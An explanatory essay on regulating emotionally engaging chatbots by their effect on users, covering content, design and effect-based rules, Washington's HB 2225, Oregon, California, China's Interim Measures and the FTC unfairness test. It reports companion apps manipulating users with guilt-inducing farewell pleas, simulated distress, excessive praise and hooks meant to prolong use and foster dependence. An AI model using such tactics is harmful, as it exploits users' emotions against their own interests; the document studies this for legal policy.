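# Regulating AI by its effect on user emotion rather than by its content

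## What it means to regulate emotional effect instead of content

Effect-based regulation of emotional AI sets legal rules for how a chatbot affects its users' feelings and attachments, whatever words it uses. It applies to emotionally engaging AI, meaning any AI system whose conversation tends to produce feelings or attachment in the user, whether or not a company sells it as a companion. Attachment is a felt bond with the AI, and one sign of it is sadness when conversations end. Most of the available legal tools are borrowed from the law of unfair business practices and the law on manipulative interface design.

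When a user of a companion app types "I'm logging off," the app might reply, "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you." The reply is a real example from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a study of how such apps respond to goodbyes. It contains no threat, sexual material, encouragement of self-harm or claim to be human, so it breaks no ordinary content rule. Banning the sentence itself would also cover harmless uses, since a friend at the door says the same words and a health app might use them to introduce a reminder about tonight's medication. The line is suspect because it comes just after the user has announced that they are leaving, and because the company may profit if they stay. The paper draws the same distinction when it separates "content-based risks", such as a harmful answer to a user in crisis, from a subtler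 "relational risk".

### Three ways to write the rule

A content-based rule forbids or requires particular words, images or subjects. For this app it might read: "A companion chatbot must not tell a departing user that it has something more to tell them." The developer can comply by switching to "By the way I took a selfie today", another line that De Freitas and colleagues quote, which appeals to the same curiosity. Duties to disclose are also content-based, since they require words. New York requires companion bots to disclose that they are not human, which addresses the risk that some people will mistake a chatbot for a person. Clare Huntington, a family law professor profiled in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, thinks the bigger danger is that people attach to a chatbot as they would to a person.

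A design-based rule forbids or requires a product feature, such as endless scrolling or a reply that delays exit. Here it might read: "When a user signals an intention to leave, the chatbot's next reply must end the conversation." That covers the secret, the selfie and any other hook in that reply, however it is worded. But it would also stop a chatbot from asking whether a user who has just written "goodbye, everyone" is safe. And it does not cover a hook that arrives before the goodbye or in a notification the next morning. This gap is large, since users gave an explicit farewell in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in the three data sets that De Freitas and colleagues checked.

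The design rule above is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, in lawyers' terms. It covers some conduct that does not cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and it misses some conduct that does.

An effect-based rule applies to a practice because of what it does, or is likely to do, to users. A rule for this app could read, "A provider must not operate a feature that causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial rise in emotional dependence among its users." Emotional dependence means continuing to rely on the AI for emotional needs even though this harms the user or displaces other support. The rule doesn't prohibit specific words or features, so the company may keep the farewell hook if it turns out to be harmless, but must remove the morning notification if that causes the harm. In principle, the rule covers exactly the harmful practices because the harm itself defines the offence,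 but somebody has to establish the effect, and every mistake in doing so reintroduces over- or under-inclusion.

### Unfairness, dark patterns and manipulation

Unfairness law is the branch of consumer protection that restricts harmful business practices even when nobody has lied. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids both "deceptive" practices, which mislead customers, and "unfair" ones. The test for unfairness considers whether a practice injures consumers, whether they could have avoided the harm, and whether benefits outweigh it. The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices considers how a practice distorts consumers' decisions. Both laws already look at consequences, which makes them attractive to anyone drafting a rule based on effects. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, accepts that general consumer law may give some relief but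 doubts that it is enough, because people experience a relationship with an AI companion rather than using it transactionally, as they might use an AI to prepare a presentation.

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the company's benefit. Older examples include a shopping site that labels the button for refusing a discount "No, I like paying full price" and a service that lets customers open an account on a phone but delete it only from a desktop computer. Users leave a companion app by saying goodbye, so a reply that tries to keep them there resembles a close button that doesn't work properly. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) identifies a weakness in this comparison. The law on dark patterns presupposes that someone acted intentionally to disadvantage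 the user or gain a commercial advantage. But a language model can produce a clingy farewell that nobody at the company wrote, because it learns from human conversation and then from a training stage that rewards the replies people prefer.

Manipulation is harder to define. Persuasion gives a person something to weigh, such as a reason or an honest offer, and lets them decide, whereas manipulation exploits a weakness or bypasses their judgement. "Your story continues tomorrow with a new chapter" is persuasion if there is a new chapter. "Please don't leave, I need you" is manipulation on almost any account when it comes from software, which has no needs. The secret in the opening example falls between the two, because curiosity is a good reason to stay if the secret is worth hearing. De Freitas and colleagues count a farewell as manipulative when it invokes a specific emotion after the user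 has clearly signalled an exit, and tries to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. They treat enjoyment as evidence against manipulation, since a user who stays because the conversation is pleasant has arguably received something of value. Their definition still depends on what a message "attempts" to do. Teo and colleagues suspect that theories based on bad intentions will need revising for AI, which may influence people without intending to.

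### The products, the money and the users

Two groups of products are at issue. The first is companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.ai, which companies offer, or people commonly use, as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) distinguishes them from general assistants by their persistent character and continuing relationship with the user, whereas a session with an assistant ends once the user has an answer. The second group is general assistants, such as ChatGPT, when people turn to them for comfort or company. The two groups are hard to separate in practice. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a particularly flattering model behind ChatGPT, people who had come to rely on it for emotional support protested, according to the news report *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

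Companion apps make their money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases inside the app. Advertising directly rewards time spent in the app. Subscriptions reward it less directly, because they depend on customers renewing, and a bond with the companion is a good reason to renew. Teo and colleagues call the business of monetising such bonds "intimacy capitalism", and warn that a company could raise its prices once users depend on the service. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that in the first half of 2026 people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps of all kinds, about double the figure for a year earlier, and more than $4 billion on purchases inside AI apps.

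Heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit, though. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) reports that by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. The chatbot was expensive to run and brought in little money. A company in that position has reason to limit unpaid use, but it also has a strong motive to turn attached users into paying ones.

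Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship depend heavily on what surveys ask. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. In the same survey, 10% of adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May 2026 survey, counts a much higher 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users", but it includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement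 in the past six months. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of adults have tried a companion app and 8% use one frequently, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's 4% unless respondents had different products in mind. Teenagers appear to use companions more than adults do. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* reports that nearly three in four American teenagers have used one and half use one regularly.

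The surveys agree more on which products people use. Pew Research Center found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.ai, with Character.ai use at 7% among those under 30. Even among the companion users that the Imagining the Digital Future Center identified, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.ai. Of these companion users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 24% would miss it "a lot" if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, and 27% said that it at times wants to keep them talking. A law confined to apps marketed as companions would therefore miss much of the emotional use. By Sensor Tower's count, the ChatGPT app alone reached a billion monthly users in May 2026. If one in a hundred of them used it for comfort, that would be ten million people.

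### For and against

The argument for effect rules is that harm can build up over many conversations. An app that delays a user's goodbye once takes a minute or two of their time. If it does so every night for a year, while remembering each confidence and never being tired or busy, the user may end up with fewer friends and a reliance they would not have chosen, and no single message in the log would look like the cause. According to Teo and colleagues, the law works well for "one-shot" harms, which cross a defined threshold and have a traceable cause, but much less well for harms that build up gradually. They add that the vulnerability itself can develop during the conversations. Rules that protect groups named in advance, such as children, would then miss an adult who was doing fine when they installed the app. An effect rule could protect that adult without requiring anyone to identify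 a single harmful message or, unless the legislature chose to require it, to prove that someone at the company meant harm.

One objection to regulating emotional effects is that they vary from person to person and are hard to foresee. Accounts of companion chatbots range from alleged deaths to users who credit the chatbot with strengthening their mental health, and Teo and colleagues argue that experiences so different cannot justify a prohibition that applies from the outset. A developer can check its product against a list of banned phrases before launch but has no comparable way to check how its customers will feel. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking with AI, and 16% said they feel worse. The same warmth may well produce both results, so a cautious company could respond to an effect rule by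 removing the warmth for everyone, including isolated people who have few other sources of it. This objection is serious for a ban that a company must satisfy before it has any users. It is somewhat weaker after launch, because a company that cannot predict how one customer will react can still compare large groups of them.

### An invented app

In an example with invented figures, an app has 1,000,000 monthly users and answers "goodbye" with an emotional plea to stay. If nothing else about the app or its users changes, 3% of users show emotional dependence with the plea switched on and 2% with it switched off.

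At the invented percentages, 30,000 of the app's million users are dependent with the plea, and 20,000 would be without it. Most of the dependent users would therefore be dependent anyway, but nothing about an individual user shows whether the plea made the difference. The app is lawful under the content-based rule as long as its plea avoids the forbidden statement. It breaks the design-based rule the first time it makes the plea, and would do so even if dependence were 2% with or without it. The effect-based rule cannot be applied until someone decides whether one extra dependent user per hundred is a "substantial" rise and shows that the plea caused it.

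## Choosing the effect that the rule names

The sample effect-based rule for the companion app applied when emotional dependence rose substantially. Its drafter could have named a milder effect, such as a feeling, a bond or a change in users' behavior. The milder the effect, the less an enforcer has to prove and the more ordinary conversation the rule covers.

### From a feeling to an injury

A rule is easiest to trigger when the effect it names is a felt emotion. The enforcer has to show that a chatbot's reply made someone feel guilty, sad or curious, and if the rule extends to replies that are "likely" to do so, the reply itself may be enough evidence. But nearly all conversation makes people feel something. A rule that named unhappiness alone would cover a weather bot that makes a couple unhappy by forecasting rain for their wedding.

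An attachment outlasts the conversation. To prove one, an enforcer needs users' own accounts, such as whether they would miss the chatbot, and some reason to think that the product created the bond rather than attracted people who already wanted one. A bigger problem is that the bond may be harmless. Many people download a companion app because they want a bond, and a rule against attachment applies equally to a widower who enjoys an evening chat and a teenager who has stopped seeing friends.

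Changed behaviour means that the user stays longer, pays more or discloses something private. Company logs record all of this, so nobody has to rely on what users say about their feelings. But the logs don't show what the user would have done without the tactic. Estimating that requires a comparison with people who never saw it. Behaviour also changes for good reasons, and someone who stays ten extra minutes because the story got interesting looks the same in the logs as someone who stays out of guilt. A rule based on changed behaviour also doesn't cover a user who leaves on time but feels miserable for the rest of the evening.

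An injury is the hardest effect to prove, because the enforcer must show both that the harm happened and that the product caused it. The harm might be lost money, worse mental health, a lapsed friendship, self-harm or emotional dependence. In the invented app, the plea raises the number of dependent users from 20,000 to 30,000. Assuming that the plea protects nobody from dependence, there is a one in three chance that it caused the dependence of a user picked at random from the 30,000. Civil courts usually require proof that the product more likely than not caused the harm, so all 30,000 could sue and lose if they relied on these statistics alone, although the plea made a third of them dependent.

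### Washington's House Bill 2225

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The enacted text, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. This definition does not mention users' emotions, and the phrase "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user" appears only in two of the four exclusions.

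One of those two exclusions covers bots used only for business, such as customer service, technical assistance or internal research. They lose the exclusion if they both sustain a relationship and produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. The other covers smart speakers and voice assistants, which lose it if they do either. The remaining exclusions cover video-game bots that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and narrow teaching tools tied to a curriculum.

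The emotional wording therefore matters little for an app like Replika, which meets the main definition anyway, but it could matter a lot for an airline's service bot that remembers each customer's complaints. If that memory amounts to a relationship, a sympathetic apology to someone who missed a funeral might bring the bot under the law.

At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, operators must tell adult users that the chatbot is not human. They must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The rules on emotional tactics apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor or when the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques". The law lists eight of these techniques and describes them as causing the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship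 with the user".

| Technique | Version of the bill that introduced it |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | Original bill |
| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | Original bill |
| Simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account | Original bill |
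| Mimicking a romantic partnership or building romantic bonds | Substitute bill |
| Outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends, exclusive reliance on the chatbot or similar "inappropriate emotional dependence" | Engrossed substitute |
| Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | Engrossed substitute |
| Statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return often | Engrossed substitute |
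| Soliciting gifts, purchases or other spending as necessary to maintain the relationship | Engrossed substitute |

The duty on operators weakened as the list of techniques grew. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) required operators to "prohibit the use of" the techniques. *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) kept that ban and extended it to chatbots directed to minors. The engrossed substitute, which incorporated the House's amendments, changed the ban to a duty to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit" the techniques, and the enacted law kept that wording.

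Under the flat ban, one guilt-inducing reply to a 15-year-old who was ending a chat would have been a breach. No company could have promised to comply, because no company can control every reply its language model produces. Under the enacted duty, the dispute will be about what the company did to prevent such replies, for instance through testing and filtering. A single guilt-inducing reply is evidence against the company but doesn't settle the case.

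An enforcer has to prove very little about the user's reaction. Three of the eight items depend on what an output was "designed to" do, which is a question of purpose. Only "building romantic bonds" seems to require that the minor respond at all. The general clause about prolonging an emotional relationship might add another element to prove, but it begins with "which" after a comma, so a court could read it as only describing the techniques.

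Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), a comment to the legislature, objected to the bill's vague definitions and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features. The objection is fair for "excessive praise" and "inappropriate emotional dependence", which the law leaves undefined. It is weaker for the item on simulated distress, because a tester can check for it by repeatedly saying goodbye to the chatbot and reading the replies.

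A violation of Washington's AI companion chatbot law automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction, actual damages and up to triple damages capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. But the Consumer Protection Act allows private suits only for injury to "business or property". A teenager who paid out of guilt toward a companion chatbot would have a more obvious claim than one who only felt guilty.

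### Oregon, California and other states

Oregon's law comes closer to naming a felt emotion. It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*. Under Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), an operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to prevent replies to a goodbye that express unsolicited, simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or that otherwise attempt to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". Because the rule covers attempts, nobody has to show that the minor felt guilty.

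The same law restricts rewards and affirmations delivered "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior" or maximising the time a minor spends with the companion. Here the drafters named a change in behaviour, but again as the operator's aim. Another clause covers statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", in which the chatbot pretends to need the child. The law lists these among statements that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human.

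Oregon's law requires an injury only when a user sues. A plaintiff must have suffered a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact", and can then recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon thus defines the duty by a mild effect but requires a severe one for a lawsuit. How much this limits lawsuits depends on whether courts accept feeling guilty for an evening as an injury in fact.

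California's Senate Bill 243, which is older and has applied since January 1, 2026, names no comparable effect. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the law's main duties as disclosing that the chatbot is not human, maintaining crisis protocols and protecting minors from sexual content. Operators must also recommend a break every three hours to users they know to be minors. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), California has no equivalent of the other two states' restrictions on manipulative engagement techniques. The invented app could make its plea to a Californian of any age without breaching this law if it met the other duties.

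By September 2026 twelve states had companion-chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nine of the twelve take effect in 2027. Most legislatures have defined these products by features an enforcer can check without interviewing users, rather than by what users feel. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, the enacted definitions generally describe a system that simulates a continuing human-like relationship, remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a discussion of the user's personal life.

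A Tennessee bill shows how broad a rule can be when it names attachment alone. As introduced, Senate Bill 1493 would have made it an offence to knowingly train AI to "provide emotional support" or to "develop an emotional relationship with" a person (text reproduced in PPC Land, 2026). The offence did not require deception, injury or the involvement of a child, so, read literally, it covered a developer who trained a chatbot to comfort the bereaved. It would have been a felony, according to a research plan by the State of Tennessee (2026), but the legislature enacted only a request for a study. Virginia's Senate Bill 796, which aims to curb emotional dependence among users of all ages, passed the state senate and was carried over to 2027, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

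### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services name emotional dependence as an effect and protect adults as well as children. Five government agencies published them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows how the agencies combined several effects.

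Article 8 prohibits pandering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. In City-Yuwa's version, these are parts of a single offence in which the pandering induces the dependence and the user's relationships suffer. The English list in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) puts an "or" before the damage to relationships, so excessive pandering would be an offence by itself.

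The Chinese wording supports the stricter reading, since there is no "or" at that point in the version given in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. On that reading, the regulator would need evidence of pandering and of damage to users' relationships, as well as evidence that the invented app's plea raises dependence.

A separate clause forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their legitimate interests, so it names both a method and its effects. 段 and colleagues conclude that the Measures target improper manipulation through simulated feeling and do not restrict emotional expression itself.

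Providers also have duties towards individual users:

- **Dependence:** They must be able to warn of excessive dependence, and may not make inducing it a goal of the service. When they find that a user shows signs of it, they must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI.
- **Long sessions:** Every user gets a reminder about usage time after each two hours of continuous use, whether or not they seem dependent.
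- **Crisis:** If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life or health is clearly in danger, or they face a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- **Leaving:** When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

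The exit duty is a design-based rule, so it would stop the invented app's plea without requiring evidence about emotions. The response to dependence is mild by comparison, because a dependent user probably already knows that the companion is software.

The agencies had considered a more intrusive rule. The December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service, and to intervene when users showed extreme emotion or addiction. It also required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide. Neither requirement is in the final text. Providers must still identify safety risks, but the specific duties now begin when they discover a problem. This spares users some emotional profiling, but it also gives providers less reason to look for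 problems. The compulsory safety assessment for services with 100,000 monthly users covers how long people use the service but not, expressly, whether they depend on it.

The final text also raises the penalties and narrows the scope to "continuing" emotional interaction, excluding customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't involve it. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent, but the final text bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors. It also drops the draft's ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives.

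The draft set no fines. Under the final text, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be ordered to stop the service and fined up to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) estimates this at about $30,000. For a large company, the order to stop the service is a greater threat than the fine.

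Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots as the rules took effect, according to Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026). The companies may have found it easier to withdraw the personas than to work out which ones fostered dependence. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures still need clearer definitions and finer categories of vulnerable people. They would add a user's mental condition as a factor, which would require providers to find out far more about their users. Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan, interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), thinks regulators have yet to settle how to balance protecting users with respecting their autonomy.

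### The same sadness from a novel and a plea

Suppose one person finishes a novel in tears and another closes the invented app in tears after its plea. Their sadness is equally strong and long-lasting. If causing sadness were wrong in itself, the novelist would be as guilty as the app company. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the wrong must depend on how the sadness was caused.

Naming a more serious effect doesn't avoid the problem. Readers lose sleep over novels, and a person who honestly ends a friendship may cause psychological harm without wronging anyone.

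Philosophical accounts of manipulation try to identify which means of influence are wrong. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence and argue that online it works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Novels are not manipulative by this definition, since readers know that the author wants to move them. The plea is a harder case because the user can read every word. The company's reason for showing it may be hidden, but if the app added, "We display this message because it keeps people here longer," the influence would no longer be hidden, and some users would still feel guilty enough to stay.

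In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) defines an influence as manipulative, whether or not it is hidden, to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition covers an open guilt trip, but it also covers much of advertising and family life, and "sufficiently" is hard to enforce. Sunstein accepts that the law rarely regulates manipulation as such, but argues that the case for doing so grows as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and the attempt to bypass deliberation becomes more successful.

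*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) separates the two cases more sharply by defining manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards that properly govern them. Sadness is an appropriate response to a sad story. Guilt is appropriate when a person has let somebody down, which a user does not do by closing an app at bedtime.

A natural way to exclude the novel is to write a rule that names both an effect and a means, such as: "A provider must not answer a user's attempt to leave with simulated distress if this causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial rise in emotional dependence." This rule would not cover the novelist or an app whose plea turns out to be harmless. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act also combines a technique with its consequences.

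This reply would let a company escape the rule by switching to another tactic. Naming a broader means, such as "exploiting emotional vulnerability", would close that gap but bring back the vagueness. A companion might also never plead with its users. It might just be patient, agreeable and available at three in the morning, and that might make more of them dependent than any guilt trip would. The Chinese prohibition on excessive pandering is an attempt to treat that agreeableness as a wrongful means, but it is hard to say when kindness becomes excessive. If no trick is involved, reminders and usage limits seem a better response than an accusation of manipulation.

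The enforcer also has to prove both the means and the effect. The means is usually easier to prove because it appears in the transcripts. Washington and Oregon largely removed the need to prove the effect. That is defensible for minors, because trying to make a child feel guilty for leaving is wrong even when the child doesn't feel guilty. The case for requiring proof of both is stronger for adults. An adult may enjoy a melodramatic companion and understand what it is, so a ban on the melodrama needs some evidence that it harms people.

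## Applying the American unfairness test

State laws on emotional tactics mostly protect minors, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can act against unfair practices that affect people of any age, even without a law that mentions chatbots. Congress set the limits of this power in 1994, in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). Under the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The FTC can cite established public policy as evidence but not as its main reason.

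The test does not depend on the company's intentions, so a case against a farewell plea could succeed even if nobody at the company wrote the plea. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also held in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (2009) that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it.

### Why emotional impact does not "ordinarily" count

The main obstacle to a case about emotional harm is a policy statement from the FTC (1980), on which Congress later based the statute. The FTC explained that a substantial injury usually involves lost money or an unwarranted risk to health or safety, and that emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair".

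The FTC was in political trouble when it wrote this. Howard Beales, a former director of its consumer protection bureau, traces the trouble to three criteria that the agency adopted in 1964. The criteria were whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. After the Supreme Court mentioned them with apparent approval in 1972, the FTC claimed that meeting any one of them made a practice unfair. It could then condemn a practice as immoral without showing that the practice hurt anybody.

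In 1978 the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Beales describes the plan as a ban on all advertising directed to children, while Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes it as a limit on advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "national nanny". Congress then let the FTC's funding lapse, closing the agency for several days, and barred it from basing new advertising rules on unfairness. The children's rule failed, and Congress did not reauthorise the agency for fourteen years.

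The 1980 statement was therefore partly a promise to stop policing morals and taste. Its example of an emotional harm that would not count is an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. Someone who finds an advertisement vulgar has suffered much less than someone who has stopped seeing friends, and the five commissioners probably did not have anything like the second case in mind.

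"Ordinarily" also allows for exceptions. In a footnote, the FTC wrote that emotional effects might count in an extreme case "where tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated", and pointed to the federal ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. The comparison helps a case against the plea, because the timing of a call can make it harassment even if every word is true. But the footnote is a little odd, because an enforcer that can prove a tangible injury hardly needs to rely on emotional effects as well.

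On one sensible reading, a product can cause a tangible injury through an emotion. Suppose a chatbot makes a user feel guilty, the guilt keeps them up until three every night, and they lose their job. The job loss is the injury, and the guilt is how the chatbot caused it. A Senate report on the 1994 law fits this reading, since it says that emotional impact "alone" is not meant to be enough.

### Emotional harm in later cases

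The FTC's clearest success with emotional harm came in the Accusearch case. The company's website sold people's confidential phone records to anyone. According to the FTC (2008), the trial judge found that some of these people faced danger from stalkers and abusers, and that people bore the cost of changing phone companies and suffered "substantial and real" emotional harms. The judge ordered the defendants to give up nearly $200,000.

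This gives limited support for treating emotional harm alone as sufficient injury. Stalking is a safety risk and a new phone contract costs money, so the FTC could have won without relying on emotional harm. The company also did not dispute the finding of injury on appeal, so the Tenth Circuit upheld the judgment without having to decide whether emotional harm would have been enough.

In 2015 the FTC brought an action against Craig Brittain, who ran a website that posted nude photographs and personal details of more than 1,000 people without their consent. The complaint, the FTC's *In the Matter of Craig Brittain*, describes women who heard from strangers and worried about their reputations and jobs. Brittain also posed as an unconnected third party and advertised removal services for $200 to $500. The FTC alleged a substantial injury without using the word "emotional", and much of the harm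 it described was fear of concrete consequences. The complaint is also weaker authority than a judgment because it contains only allegations.

The FTC went further in a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software. According to JD Supra's *LabMD Scores Early Win in FTC Appeal*, the agency held that an intangible privacy harm could be a substantial injury. At LabMD's request, the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order during the company's appeal in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016). There was no evidence that any patient had suffered a tangible harm, and the judges found it "not clear" that the statute could reasonably cover intangible harm.

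That ruling dealt only with the suspension, so it did not finally decide what counts as an injury. It is still a bad sign for a case based on feelings. The judges had these doubts even though courts then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own statute, a duty the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

An enforcer can avoid much of this difficulty by presenting the injury as a risk to health. The 1980 statement cites a company that gave out free razor blades in a way that let small children reach them, which risked physical injury rather than emotional impact. If a chatbot makes depression worse or leads a user to stop treatment, the enforcer can likewise plead an injury to health, even though the chatbot caused it by affecting the user's feelings.

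Another possibility is to add up small harms, since the FTC accepts that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The standard example is Orkin, a pest-control company that broke its promise of a fixed annual fee in 207,000 contracts. By Beales' account, each customer lost only about seven dollars a year, but the company collected more than $7.5 million. This approach works less well for emotions than for money, because a minute of guilt is still only an emotional impact even if a million users feel it.

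### The injury in the invented app

In the invented app, the plea adds 10,000 dependent users (3% minus 2% of 1,000,000). Suppose that the FTC can prove this.

The number is large enough, at about ten times the number of people whose photographs Brittain posted. It is less certain that the harm is of the right kind. Courts recognise the injury if emotional dependence causes a user to lose sleep, money or a job. Someone who phones their sister less often has also lost something valuable, but a company would call that loss subjective, and the 1980 statement would support its argument.

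The FTC would therefore need to find out what happened to the 10,000. If one in ten became ill enough to need treatment (another invented figure), the plea would have injured the health of 1,000 people, which would be a much stronger case than 10,000 high scores on a questionnaire about dependence.

The company might also argue that injury isn't "likely", because the plea raises each user's risk of dependence by only one percentage point. In LabMD, the Eleventh Circuit did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. This argument fails once the plea has been running for a while, because the FTC can then prove that it "causes" injury and doesn't have to rely on "likely".

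The argument still seems wrong before launch, although it is stronger then. Under the statute, the test is whether the practice is likely to injure consumers. A feature that gives each of a million people an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of dependence is almost certain to make thousands of them dependent, even though it is unlikely to affect any particular person.

### Avoiding the harm when the plea makes it harder to leave

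Most adults can escape the plea in a second by closing the app, which is a real problem for the FTC. Beales argues that if consumers could have chosen differently, the agency should respect their choice, because otherwise it could ban fast food and fast cars. On this view, unwise choices are a reason to educate consumers rather than sue the seller.

But the FTC has never treated an injury as reasonably avoidable just because consumers could have avoided it. In its 1980 statement, the agency acknowledged that people could avoid almost any injury, for example by hiring experts to test each product, but that this may cost too much to be practical. The agency looks for conduct that "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to consumers' free decisions. One of its examples is a dance studio whose sales teams applied emotional pressure and refused to let customers leave the room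 until they signed a contract.

The nearest online example is a case against a man named Zuccarini, who registered about 6,000 misspelled versions of popular web addresses. People who mistyped an address landed on a page that took over their browser, and closing one window opened several more. By Beales' account, escaping could take up to twenty minutes unless they turned off the computer and lost their work. Beales contrasts this with an ordinary pop-up advertisement, which uses similar technology but causes almost no injury because people can easily close it.

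The invented plea falls somewhere between the pop-up and the dance studio. It puts emotional pressure on a user who is trying to leave but doesn't prevent them from leaving. A court that thinks of obstacles as physical or technical would probably decide that the user could have left.

A better argument for the FTC is that users don't know about the danger. In a case about International Harvester tractors, whose tanks could spray hot fuel, the accident rate was below 0.001%, but the FTC still found the risk unavoidable because buyers had no way to learn of it. Chatbot users are in a similar position because each sees only their own conversations, while the company can compare users who see the plea with users who don't. The fact that 99 in 100 users come to no extra harm doesn't show that the remaining one could have avoided harm.

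Whether a user could have avoided the harm also depends on timing. Leaving is easy on the first evening, when the user has no reason to leave for good. A year later the user may have good reason, but by then dependence makes leaving hard. If a court judges avoidability by the first evening alone, almost no harm that builds up slowly will meet the test.

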